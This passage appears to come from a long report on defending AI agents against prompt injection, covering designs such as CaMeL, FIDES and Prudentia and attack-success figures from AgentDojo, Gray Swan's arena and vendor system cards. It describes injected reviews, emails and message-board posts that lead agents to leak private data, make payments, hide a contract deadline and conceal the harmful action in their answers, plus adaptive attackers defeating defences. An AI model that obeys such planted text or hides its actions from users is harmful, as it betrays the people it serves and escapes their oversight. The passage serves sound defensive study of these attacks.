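| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Change the answer, since this pattern mainly stops direct injection |

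For the shoe shop, an action selector could offer customers a link to their last order or to the page for changing a password. No review could affect it, but it couldn't tell customers whether the boots run small. The other patterns let agents do more but give weaker protection. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents built on current kinds of language model are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees, so they recommend building agents for narrower jobs.

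A simpler rule for preventing data theft is that an assistant should never combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. Willison, who popularised the rule in 2025, calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". EchoLeak was possible because Microsoft's Copilot had all three, and removing any one would have stopped the theft. The third can be easy to overlook, because even a link in an answer can carry private data to whoever runs the website. The rule doesn't cover other kinds of harm, though. If an assistant reads reviews and can issue refunds, a planted review could cost the shop money without any data leaving it.

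### An email task in CaMeL

Many useful assistants need all three abilities. An office assistant, for example, needs to read incoming mail, look things up in the user's files and send replies. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduced CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design that is meant to make this combination safe. CaMeL uses two models, following the dual LLM pattern that Willison proposed in 2023, and tags each piece of data with its source and who may read it.

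Suppose an employee asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the messages of a team channel and email him that the meeting is at three. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain CaMeL with a similar task. It goes through these steps:

1. The planning model reads the employee's request and the descriptions of the tools. It does not see any of the channel's messages. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, roughly like this:

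```
messages = read_channel("general")
address = ask_reader("Find Bob's email address", messages)
send_email(address, "The meeting is at three")
```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the first line. It stores the messages under the name `messages` and tags them with their source and the people who may read them.

3. The interpreter runs the second line by passing the messages to the reading model, which has no tools. This model must return an email address. The interpreter stores the address and gives it tags based on those of the messages, since that is where it came from.

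4. Before running the third line, the interpreter checks the developer's policies. A policy is a small Python function that receives the name of the tool, the values the program wants to give it and their tags. It either allows the call or refuses it.

5. If the policies allow the call, the interpreter sends the email. The planning model never sees Bob's address, because it wrote the program using only the name `address`.

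Suppose someone has posted a message in the channel telling the assistant to send the company's files to a stranger. The planning model never reads the message, and no line of the program opens any files. The reading model might follow the instruction, but it can only return an address. The attacker could make it return the wrong address, so the policy in step 4 still matters.

A policy could require the recipient's address to come from a trusted source. CaMeLoT includes a rule of this kind for direct messages. Such a policy would stop the email from going to the attacker's address, but it would also block the harmless version of the task, because Bob's real address came from the same untrusted channel. The employee would have to type the address, or the developer would have to let the assistant look it up in a trusted staff directory.

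A looser policy could check only that the recipient is allowed to read the contents. It would let the email go to Bob, but it might also let it go to a stranger, since a note about a meeting time may not be marked as private. The developer has to decide whether it is worse to block a legitimate email or to let one go to a stranger.

*AGENTCAP* (2026) describes a similar check, in which a gateway between an agent and its tools rejects a payment if the recipient's details come only from untrusted content. The gateway still allows payments that the user has authorised. This stricter policy is easier to justify for payments than for a note about a meeting.

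### What CaMeL guarantees

CaMeL's main guarantee is that the agent can only follow a program determined by the user's request and other trusted information. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this control-flow integrity. If the program contains a choice, such as replying only if an email contains a question, untrusted text can affect which branch the agent takes but can't add a branch. This holds even if the model that reads the untrusted text obeys every injected command, so the guarantee doesn't depend on training a model to resist them.

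An injection can leak private data without changing the plan. In one example from *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal analysis of agent designs, an injection makes the reading model quote private notes in a reply that the program was already going to send. CaMeL's tags are meant to prevent such leaks by marking the reply as containing private material. If the interpreter then refuses to send it, an attacker who can see the refused request and its contents may still learn something about the notes. Showing only which tool the interpreter refused to use is harmless in that example.

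The extra protection makes systems less useful, and estimates of the loss vary. Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, put the losses in published tests of CaMeL and a similar system at up to 30%.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports a sharper trade-off between security and usefulness in new runs of CaMeL. With policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack but became much less useful. With policies off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded on the model MiMo-v2.5. Two attacks in another category also succeeded without policies, in a task where the user had asked the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely. This gave the file authority over the agent, and CaMeL's developers consider such cases outside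 its scope.

The guarantee also applies only to a single agent, while many applications now divide work among several. One agent may look up data, another send messages, and a third assign tasks to both. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that protecting each agent with CaMeL does not protect the whole system, because text that one agent handles as data can reach the next as part of its instructions. Their extension, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents separately.

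On a version of AgentDojo with several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when CaMeL protected each agent, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The last two rates differ little in this test, so the main reason to use multi-CaMeL is that it restores the guarantee. Agents using it completed fewer tasks, though the loss was modest for the strongest models.

### Who writes the policies

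Policies take work to write, and mistakes in them can let attacks through or stop legitimate tasks. A shop whose agent has two or three tools may need only a few rules, but an agent that operates a whole computer by looking at the screen and clicking could need rules for almost anything. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) argues that people can't write policies for such agents entirely by hand, and that a model trained to write them could get them wrong. Its design therefore restricts how the planning model can call the reading model and adds redundant checks on the reading model's work, without using policies.

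CaMeL's policies also apply to one tool call at a time, so they can't easily express a rule about the order of events. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team that requires approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeL would detect the missing approval only when it reached that step, perhaps after a long investigation. CaMeLoT checks the whole program before running it. If a possible path through the program breaks a rule, CaMeLoT sends the planning model a description of that path and prompts it for a corrected program. The check simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe programs.

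### Trust labels in FIDES

CaMeL writes its whole program in advance, which is awkward when the right next step depends on what an email says. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft system that lets the agent decide each step as it goes. FIDES uses information-flow control, an older security method that labels data and tracks the labels as software copies and combines the data.

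Each piece of data in FIDES has two labels. One says whether the data is trusted, and the other lists the people who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, x and y, the result is trusted only if both pieces are, and

readers(x and y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

If Ana, Bob and Carla may read one document, and Bob, Carla and Dev may read another, only Bob and Carla may read a summary of both.

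FIDES checks these labels before the agent uses a tool. One policy allows an action with consequences, such as a bank transfer, only if no untrusted data influenced it. Another allows the agent to send data only to people who are permitted to read it. The second policy doesn't stop an injection from making the agent send a message, but it limits who can receive private information.

FIDES hides untrusted text from the agent in named variables, as CaMeL does, and has a separate model without tools read it. If the agent read an untrusted email directly, FIDES would treat everything it did afterwards as influenced by that email. The agent can open a variable if it needs to, but it then loses permission to take some actions.

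Sometimes the agent needs to know only a small part of what the text says. Suppose a user asks it to check three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. The reading model can answer yes or no, and a policy can allow the agent to act on that answer because a single yes or no can't contain an instruction. The reading model then extracts the date and the names of those attending, and FIDES passes them to the calendar without showing them to the planning model. A dishonest email could still create an unwanted meeting. (Costa and colleagues left these restricted answers out of their main tests, because most of the benchmark's tasks did not need them.)

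In tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, 152 injections succeeded against a basic agent and 21 against FIDES when neither used policies. With policies, none succeeded against either. The policies therefore provide the security, and FIDES is useful because it lets the agent complete more tasks while obeying them. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed when there was no attack.

| Kind of task | Basic agent | Basic agent with policies | FIDES | FIDES with policies |
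|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 63.5% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 50.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 65.0% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 63.8% | 47.6% |

The basic agent lost most of its usefulness for banking and Slack when policies were enforced, while FIDES kept more of it. The basic agent did better than FIDES in travel because the policies allowed most of the tools it needed and GPT-4o sometimes made mistakes with FIDES's variables. With o1, a stronger model at the time, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Some of the tasks that failed under the policies are ones the policies are supposed to stop, such as reading a bill and making whatever payment it specifies.

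"None succeeded" means that no attack broke the rules that Costa and colleagues had chosen. AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successful attacks against FIDES with policies, but they excluded these after reading the results. The cases they excluded across all the agents included actions that the policies allowed and attacks that only altered some text.

Those rules don't require the agent's answers to be true. Costa and colleagues point out that a planted email could make the reading model return an empty summary, which FIDES would then send to the right person. CaMeL has the same limit, and neither system would stop Robin from passing on a false returns period.

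### Asking the user first

Many agents ask for confirmation before they send an email, delete a file or spend money. A user who reads each request carefully can stop both injected actions and the model's own mistakes.

People who see many confirmation requests tend to start approving them without reading, a problem known as confirmation fatigue. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues add that users may not understand what they are approving. Few people can judge a technical command, and a long email is harder to check through a voice assistant than on a screen. Even a careful reader may miss private information concealed in a draft.

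Kolluri and colleagues, several of whom also worked on FIDES, argue that information-flow control can help by reserving these requests for actions that policies can't approve. They also object to how earlier studies measured usefulness. Those studies counted a task as failed if a defended agent needed permission, but compared the result with an undefended agent that could act without asking. In practice, a company would probably make the undefended agent ask about every important action.

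They therefore counted the approvals each agent needed for the AgentDojo tasks it completed, assuming that a person would approve every necessary action and stop any caused by an attack. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the basic agent needed 48.2 approvals on average over the whole benchmark, and FIDES needed 18.8. The basic agent completed 24.3% of the tasks with no approvals, compared with 50.1% for FIDES.

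Their own system, Prudentia, raised that figure to 59.1%. It gives the planning model the policies, so the model can look for a way to do the task without breaking them. It can also ask the user to vouch for a document before reading it. If an email contains a to-do list with ten actions, the user can approve the email once instead of approving each action. This saves effort, but a user who vouches for a poisoned email also approves any instructions injected into it.

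With o4-mini, Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks than FIDES (73.2% against 75.7%) but needed about half as many approvals (19.2 against 36.8). These counts measure how often the agents would interrupt someone, but no real users took part, so the results don't show whether people make better decisions when they see fewer requests. Kolluri and colleagues note that the labels can replace approvals only where the approvals are meant to stop attacks. A company may still want a person to check a large payment in case the model has misunderstood the request.

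### Google Workspace's layers

Gavish, a member of Google's AI security team, describes how Google layers several of these methods in Workspace, its office software, where the Gemini assistant can read emails and documents written by outsiders.

The first group consists of fixed rules. Workspace asks users to confirm certain actions, cleans up web addresses to make it harder to send data out through a link, and limits which tools the assistant may use one after another. Such a limit could, for example, prevent the assistant from sending a file immediately after reading a stranger's email. Google manages these rules centrally, so it can respond to a new attack by changing a setting, which is quicker than retraining a model.

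The second group relies on models. Google trains detectors on known attacks and software-generated variations of them, and it adjusts the instructions of other language models used in the defence. It also trains Gemini itself to ignore commands in the data it reads. Google learns of new attacks from its own testers, automated attack tools, public reports and outside researchers, whom it pays for the weaknesses they find.

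These layers can make up for some of one another's weaknesses. If a detector misses a new kind of command, a rule on tool use can still stop the resulting action. Such rules don't check whether a summary is accurate, but a detector might flag an instruction to distort it. Google measures each improvement by simulating attacks on Gmail, Docs and other applications with and without it. Gavish says that training has lowered the success rate of attacks without making Gemini less efficient, but gives no figures, so customers can't tell how much protection each layer adds.

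## How well the defences hold up in tests and in use

Google doesn't say how much each of its layers helps, but Anthropic and OpenAI publish attack success rates in their system cards, the test reports they release with new models. Even for a single model, these rates vary widely between tests, from 0% to 91% for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026. The first four rows of the table come from Anthropic's card for Opus 5, and the last two from its September card for a newer model, Claude Fable 5.1. In every row, the model reasoned before acting.

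| Test of Claude Opus 5 | Injection safeguards | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web browsing, 10 attempts per scenario | Auto mode | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Web browsing, 10 attempts per scenario | None | 3.70% | 11 of 129 |
| Attacks from a public competition | None | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 attempts |
| Coding, automated attacker, 200 attempts per scenario | None | 0.56% | 13 of 40 |
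| Coding, stronger attacker, 200 attempts per scenario | Detectors | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker, 200 attempts per scenario | None | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |

### Why the rates differ

The 0% is for a product with extra safeguards; the model alone let 3.70% of the same attacks through. In auto mode, detectors scan incoming text for injected commands, and a separate classifier blocks dangerous tool calls. How much such safeguards help depends on their quality. In Anthropic's earlier browser tests of Claude Opus 4.5, attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone, 7.6% with the company's older safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones.

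How often attacks succeed also depends on the agent's task, so developers can't judge an agent that browses websites by its results in coding. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding environment never succeeded in 200 attempts. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts the rate reached 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards.

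The model's settings also affect how often attacks succeed. In the September tests of computer use, 0.18% of attempts succeeded against Opus 5 when it reasoned first and 3.57% when it did not. Anthropic's July card had given 0.39% for Opus 5 without reasoning, but the testers had left reasoning on by mistake.

The largest difference comes from the attacker. Both coding attackers in the table are versions of Shade, an automated tool from the security firm Gray Swan. Gray Swan trained the first version on the 40 test scenarios using earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged against Opus 5. The second version trained for longer and on more varied attacks, again on the scenarios it would later face. Anthropic considers this much more generous to the attacker than real conditions, but plans to use it as its main coding test from now on.

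The model named in a result may not have written all the answers. In the September tests, Anthropic left on the classifiers that pass suspected hacking or biology requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. With the first version of Shade, Opus 5's rate was 2.68%, compared with 0.56% in July, and Opus 4.8 produced 57% of the answers. Customers' requests are passed to the older model in the same way, so the higher figure may be closer to what they experience.

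### One attempt or many

If every attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is

P(k) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Results for Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, make it possible to check this formula. Gray Swan had collected attacks from a public competition and kept those that worked on several models. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, one attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time, ten attempts 33.6% and a hundred attempts 63%. (Gray Swan ran one version of the test with indirect attacks only and another that added direct attacks and jailbreaks. The Decoder doesn't specify which version these figures are from.)

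| Attempts | Formula with p = 4.7% | Observed | Two groups of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% | 34.0% |
| 100 | 99.2% | 63% | 63.0% |

The formula does fairly well at ten attempts but fails at a hundred, where it predicts that an attack would succeed in almost every case. A simple explanation, shown in the last column, would be that 37% of cases resist every attack and each attempt on the other 63% succeeds about 7.5% of the time. The average success rate per attempt would still be 4.7%, but attacks could never succeed in more than 63% of cases, however many attempts were made. These figures were chosen to fit the results for one and a hundred attempts, so only the ten-attempt row tests the explanation, and there the prediction is within half a percentage point of the result. Real cases surely vary more gradually than this.

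When some cases are easier to attack than others, the success rate after repeated attempts is always lower than the formula predicts. Take two cases, one in which attacks always work and one in which they never do. The average success rate is 50%, so the formula predicts 75% after two attempts, but the true figure stays at 50%. The coding results for Opus 5 show the same effect. With 0.56% of attempts succeeding and 200 attempts per scenario, the formula predicts at least one success in 27 of the 40 scenarios, but Shade succeeded in 13.

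This is good for developers whose applications are among the resistant cases but bad for the others, because an attacker who finds a weak case can exploit it repeatedly. The formula also assumes that attackers learn nothing from their failures, so one who studies each failed attempt may do better than it predicts.

In the card for Opus 4.5, Anthropic acknowledged that determined attackers with time to work on specific weaknesses would probably succeed more often. The company presented its results to show progress, "not to claim the problem is solved".

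### AgentDojo and attackers who adapt

Researchers tested many of the defences in the last two sections on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates four settings (an office, a bank, a travel service and a Slack workspace) and has 97 tasks that a user might give an agent. To test security, it plants a competing goal, such as sending money to a stranger, in the data that the agent's tools return. Software then checks whether the agent finished the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's goal. Both scores are necessary because an agent that did nothing would resist every attack but finish none of the user's tasks.

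AgentDojo covers agents that call tools, but not coding agents or agents that operate a screen. It doesn't measure whether the user would notice the attack, and it isn't regularly updated. Its most important limit is that the attacks supplied with it are fixed, so a defence can score well by stopping those particular attacks, and researchers can keep adjusting it until it does.

In "The Attacker Moves Second" (October 2025), Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, using attacks adapted to each defence. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some of the attacks were automated, and others came from an online competition with more than 500 participants. Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but in these tests the rate was above 90% for most of the 12. Fixed attacks, which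 were not adapted to the defence, never succeeded in the competition's scenarios, while the human participants succeeded in all of them.

Spotlighting, which marks retrieved text, and sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after it, both work through the prompt. AgentDojo's own attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but an automated attacker that adapted to them succeeded over 95% of the time against both. Human participants produced 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on sandwiching. The researchers saw no measurable difference between the types of attack that worked with these defences and without them. They describe spotlighting as the use of delimiters, so the result is weaker evidence about datamarking and encoding.

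A second group of defences, including StruQ and Meta-SecAlign, trains the model on attacks, in the hope that seeing enough varied attacks will help it resist new ones. Most of the rest were detectors. None of the 12 defences was robust against an attacker who adapted to it.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a large amount of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much that would cost. They argue that a defence offers no real protection if it can be broken in a day on a cluster of processors. That standard is right for a bank or a government, but cost still matters for the shoe shop, since few people would rent a cluster to get a free pair of boots. The danger for the shop is that somebody else will find the attack and publish it.

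The study also tested each defence alone and used different benchmarks for different defences, so its results can't be used to rank them or to show how well several would work together. All 12 defences try to make the model resist the attack or to detect it. CaMeL and FIDES instead restrict what an agent can do after an attack has succeeded, so the findings don't apply to them.

### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

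Gray Swan ran another public competition with AI companies and the British and American governments' AI institutes, this time only on indirect injection against agents. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models over three weeks, for prizes totalling $40,000. Agents called tools in 18 of the 41 scenarios, wrote code in 15 and operated a screen in eight.

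In each scenario, an agent was partway through an ordinary task when it read text that the participant controlled, such as a review, an email or a code comment. The attack had to make the agent take a specific harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, keep its final answer from revealing this. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A successful attack makes the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, so the user gets what looks like a normal answer and misses the deadline.

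Software checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and in most scenarios a model graded how well the final answer hid it. Participants succeeded 8,648 times. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5%, and most often against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5%. More capable models were only slightly more robust, if at all. Some attack strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several companies' models.

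These percentages depend heavily on what counts as an attempt. A participant could try an attack, look at the agent's response and decide whether to submit it for judging. The 8,648 successes are 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions. Dziemian and colleagues divide by all attempts, so their rates include beginners' failures and first drafts. This probably explains much of why Opus 4.5's rate is 0.5% here but 4.7% for a single attempt in Gray Swan's other test, which used only attacks that had already worked on several models.

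Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks. Participants could read the whole conversation before writing their text, knew exactly which action the agent had to take, and could see which tools it had used. A stranger who plants a review in the shoe shop knows none of this about the customers who will later ask about boots.

However, "upper bound" refers only to what the attacker knew, and a more skilful attacker with the same knowledge could do better. GPT-Red, for example, succeeded in far more scenarios than people did on what OpenAI describes as an internal copy of this arena. The competition also excluded attacks that unfold over several turns. Most of the models had their reasoning switched off, which may have made some of them easier to attack. The number of successes against each model kept growing in proportion to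 the number of attempts, so participants hadn't run out of attacks when the competition ended.

### Later models on the Arena's attacks

Gray Swan still holds competitions and turns the best attacks into a benchmark for new models. The version for the first quarter of 2026 had 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. By September, a larger version had about 1,800 attacks, which covered 37 scenarios in Anthropic's tests. The table shows the average probability that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts. The figures come from the two companies' system cards and, for Fable 5's first figure, from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

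| Model | First-quarter benchmark | Larger benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% | 6.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | 9.2% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% | – |

Attack success rates have fallen quickly. OpenAI cut its rate by more than two-thirds between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.1 let through 0.1% of single attempts. Its remaining weakness was mostly in operating a screen, where attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 4.1% of the time, compared with 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in calling tools, the setting most like Robin's.

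The models that appear in both columns did worse on the larger benchmark. The new attacks and scenarios are a more likely cause than the small change in testing conditions, because Anthropic found that passing requests to an older model didn't weaken its models on this benchmark. A score from a fixed benchmark can therefore go out of date within months, even when the model stays the same.

Comparisons between companies are less certain than comparisons between one company's models. Anthropic had its own models tested without special protection against injection, while Gray Swan reached the models of Anthropic's competitors through their public services, which may have had such protection. Any such protection would favour the competitors. OpenAI's figure for Astra comes from a version with safeguards on and is based on 1,810 attacks, while Anthropic's tests used 1,804.

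The benchmark also favours every model in the table because nobody had adjusted the attacks to the models being scored. Attacks work best on the models they were written for, so Anthropic reports results only for models that were not targets in the competitions. This makes the comparison fairer, but the table shows only how well the models resist attacks written for other models. An attacker who worked directly on Fable 5.1 might do better.

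OpenAI's two sets of results for GPT-6 Astra show how much the choice of attacks matters. In the company's own tests with GPT-Red, 0.21% of indirect attacks succeeded. At that rate, the formula gives a 3.1% chance of success within 15 attempts, compared with the 8.5% that Gray Swan measured. Differences in difficulty between cases can't explain the gap, because they can only lower the result. If attempts on the same scenario are independent, a success rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts requires single attempts to succeed at least 0.6% of the time on average. Gray Swan's attacks were therefore probably at least about three times as effective against Astra as GPT-Red's, even though they came from competitions held before Astra's release.

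Anthropic and OpenAI have both released newer models since these tests, and the figures above don't cover them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) is dated 9 November, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated 17 November.

### Whether the problem is nearly solved

When Opus 5 came out, some people thought that injection might be close to solved. In a post that Willison (2026) quotes, Anthropic's Boris Cherny called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet" and found this more exciting than any of its other scores. The Decoder's headline suggested that the model might have solved injection in browsers, although the article made clear that the 0% result depended on auto mode.

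Opus 5 resisted attacks much better than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on the same tests. Without safeguards, browser attacks succeeded 31.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 3.70% against Opus 5. The first version of Shade succeeded in 7.03% of its coding attempts against Opus 4.8 and 0.56% against Opus 5.

However, the browser result doesn't rule out that 2.3% of the situations a browser agent meets are vulnerable. If that were the rate, a random sample of 129 scenarios would still produce no successful attacks about 5% of the time (0.977¹²⁹ ≈ 0.05). The scenarios weren't a random sample, either. In the September version of the test, which had 110 scenarios, Anthropic developed the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7 and then reused them on newer models. Attackers who had practised against auto mode itself might have found a way past it. Even without that practice, one attack got through auto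 mode in September, in a test of Fable 5 where Opus 4.8 was answering in its place.

Stronger attackers have also overturned good results before. The second version of Shade appeared less than two months after the July card and succeeded in all 40 coding scenarios against Opus 5. Detectors cut its success rate per attempt from 91% to 18%, but it still succeeded at least once in every scenario. If all the scenarios were equally difficult, an attacker would need five or six attempts on average to succeed with detectors on.

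Anthropic argues that real attackers rarely have these advantages, because they don't know how their target is set up and repeated attempts increase the chance of detection. This is persuasive for a company's private agent, but less so for a product that anyone can buy, because an attacker can open an account, practise on their own copy of the assistant for as long as they like, and send the victim only an attack that worked.

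The results for Fable 5.1 are more encouraging. The stronger Shade succeeded in 57% of attempts, but every success came from an answer written by Opus 4.8, an older model. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack, though these may have been easier because the classifiers had sent everything that resembled hacking to Opus 4.8. Still, the result suggests that the older model was the weakest part of the product. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

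A model can also do well on injection benchmarks and fail a test that looks slightly different. OpenAI put agents in a simulated browser where they could come across a message board whose posts encouraged them to disclose private information or approve unauthorised access. GPT-5.6 Sol used the board in 84% of trials and followed the improper instructions in 52%. OpenAI had designed and revised this test to bring out the behaviour, so 52% isn't a typical rate. But the same model had resisted more than 96% of GPT-Red's indirect attacks, and a message board is another place where strangers can write text. GPT-6 Astra used the board in 27% of trials and never followed the instructions.

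Most applications don't run on the best model. In Anthropic's September comparison, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts between 24% and 53% of the time against most of the other companies' models, though only 9.2% of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash. Within OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, the rate rose from 20.0% for Sol to 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna. A shop choosing a model for Robin will consider price as well as security, and a cheaper model may well be several times easier to attack.

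A more expensive model isn't always more secure, however. With reasoning on, the stronger Shade succeeded in 19% of attempts against Claude Sonnet 5, far fewer than against Opus 5. On the first-quarter benchmark, attacks succeeded less often against Opus 5 (2.0%) than against Sonnet 5 (5.9%). The model with the best overall score may not be the safest for a particular job, so developers will learn more from results on similar work.

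### Attacks outside the laboratory

A low success rate can still mean many successful attacks if enough agents read the planted text. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a particular victim. The expected number of hijacked agents is

expected hijacks = pages read × share of pages with an injection × success rate

The scan that Rai cites found confirmed injections on roughly one page in 100,000. If agents read a hypothetical one billion web pages a day, they would encounter about 10,000 injected pages. About ten attacks a day would succeed at Fable 5.1's single-attempt rate of 0.1%, and about 310 at GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of 3.1%.

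This estimate could be too high or too low. Benchmark attacks are the best of thousands, while Google's scan of web archives found mostly pranks and experiments, so attacks on real pages probably succeed less often. But attackers can choose pages that many agents visit, or email people directly, and no scan of the public web covers inboxes. Successes would also come in clusters, because an attack that works on one copy of an assistant will probably work on many others, so a day with no successful attacks could be followed by one with thousands.

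The growth in malicious injections that Google measured shows how often people try, but gives no indication of how often they succeed.

Not all the public cases described in earlier sections involved retrieved text. EchoLeak did, but it had no known victims. SearchLeak, from June 2026, required the victim to click a link, and in the 2025 espionage campaign the hackers instructed the agent directly as its users.

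OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra also discusses a 2026 security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The card links the incident to agents attempting very difficult hacking exercises and to contact between agents, which led OpenAI to develop the message-board test. It treats the incident as a failure to respect limits, not as an injection by an outsider.

None of these cases is a confirmed theft in 2026 through text an assistant had retrieved. That is only weak evidence that such thefts are rare, because victims may not notice them. In most of the Arena's scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent's final answer showed no sign of it. Users could find the harmful action in the agent's log, but Dziemian and colleagues consider these logs too long and complicated for people to check in practice.

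Live tests on finished products could narrow the gap between laboratory results and real use. Anthropic used to report results from a bug bounty, in which it paid outsiders to attack its latest model directly, but it was still setting up the bounty for Opus 5 when it published that model's card.
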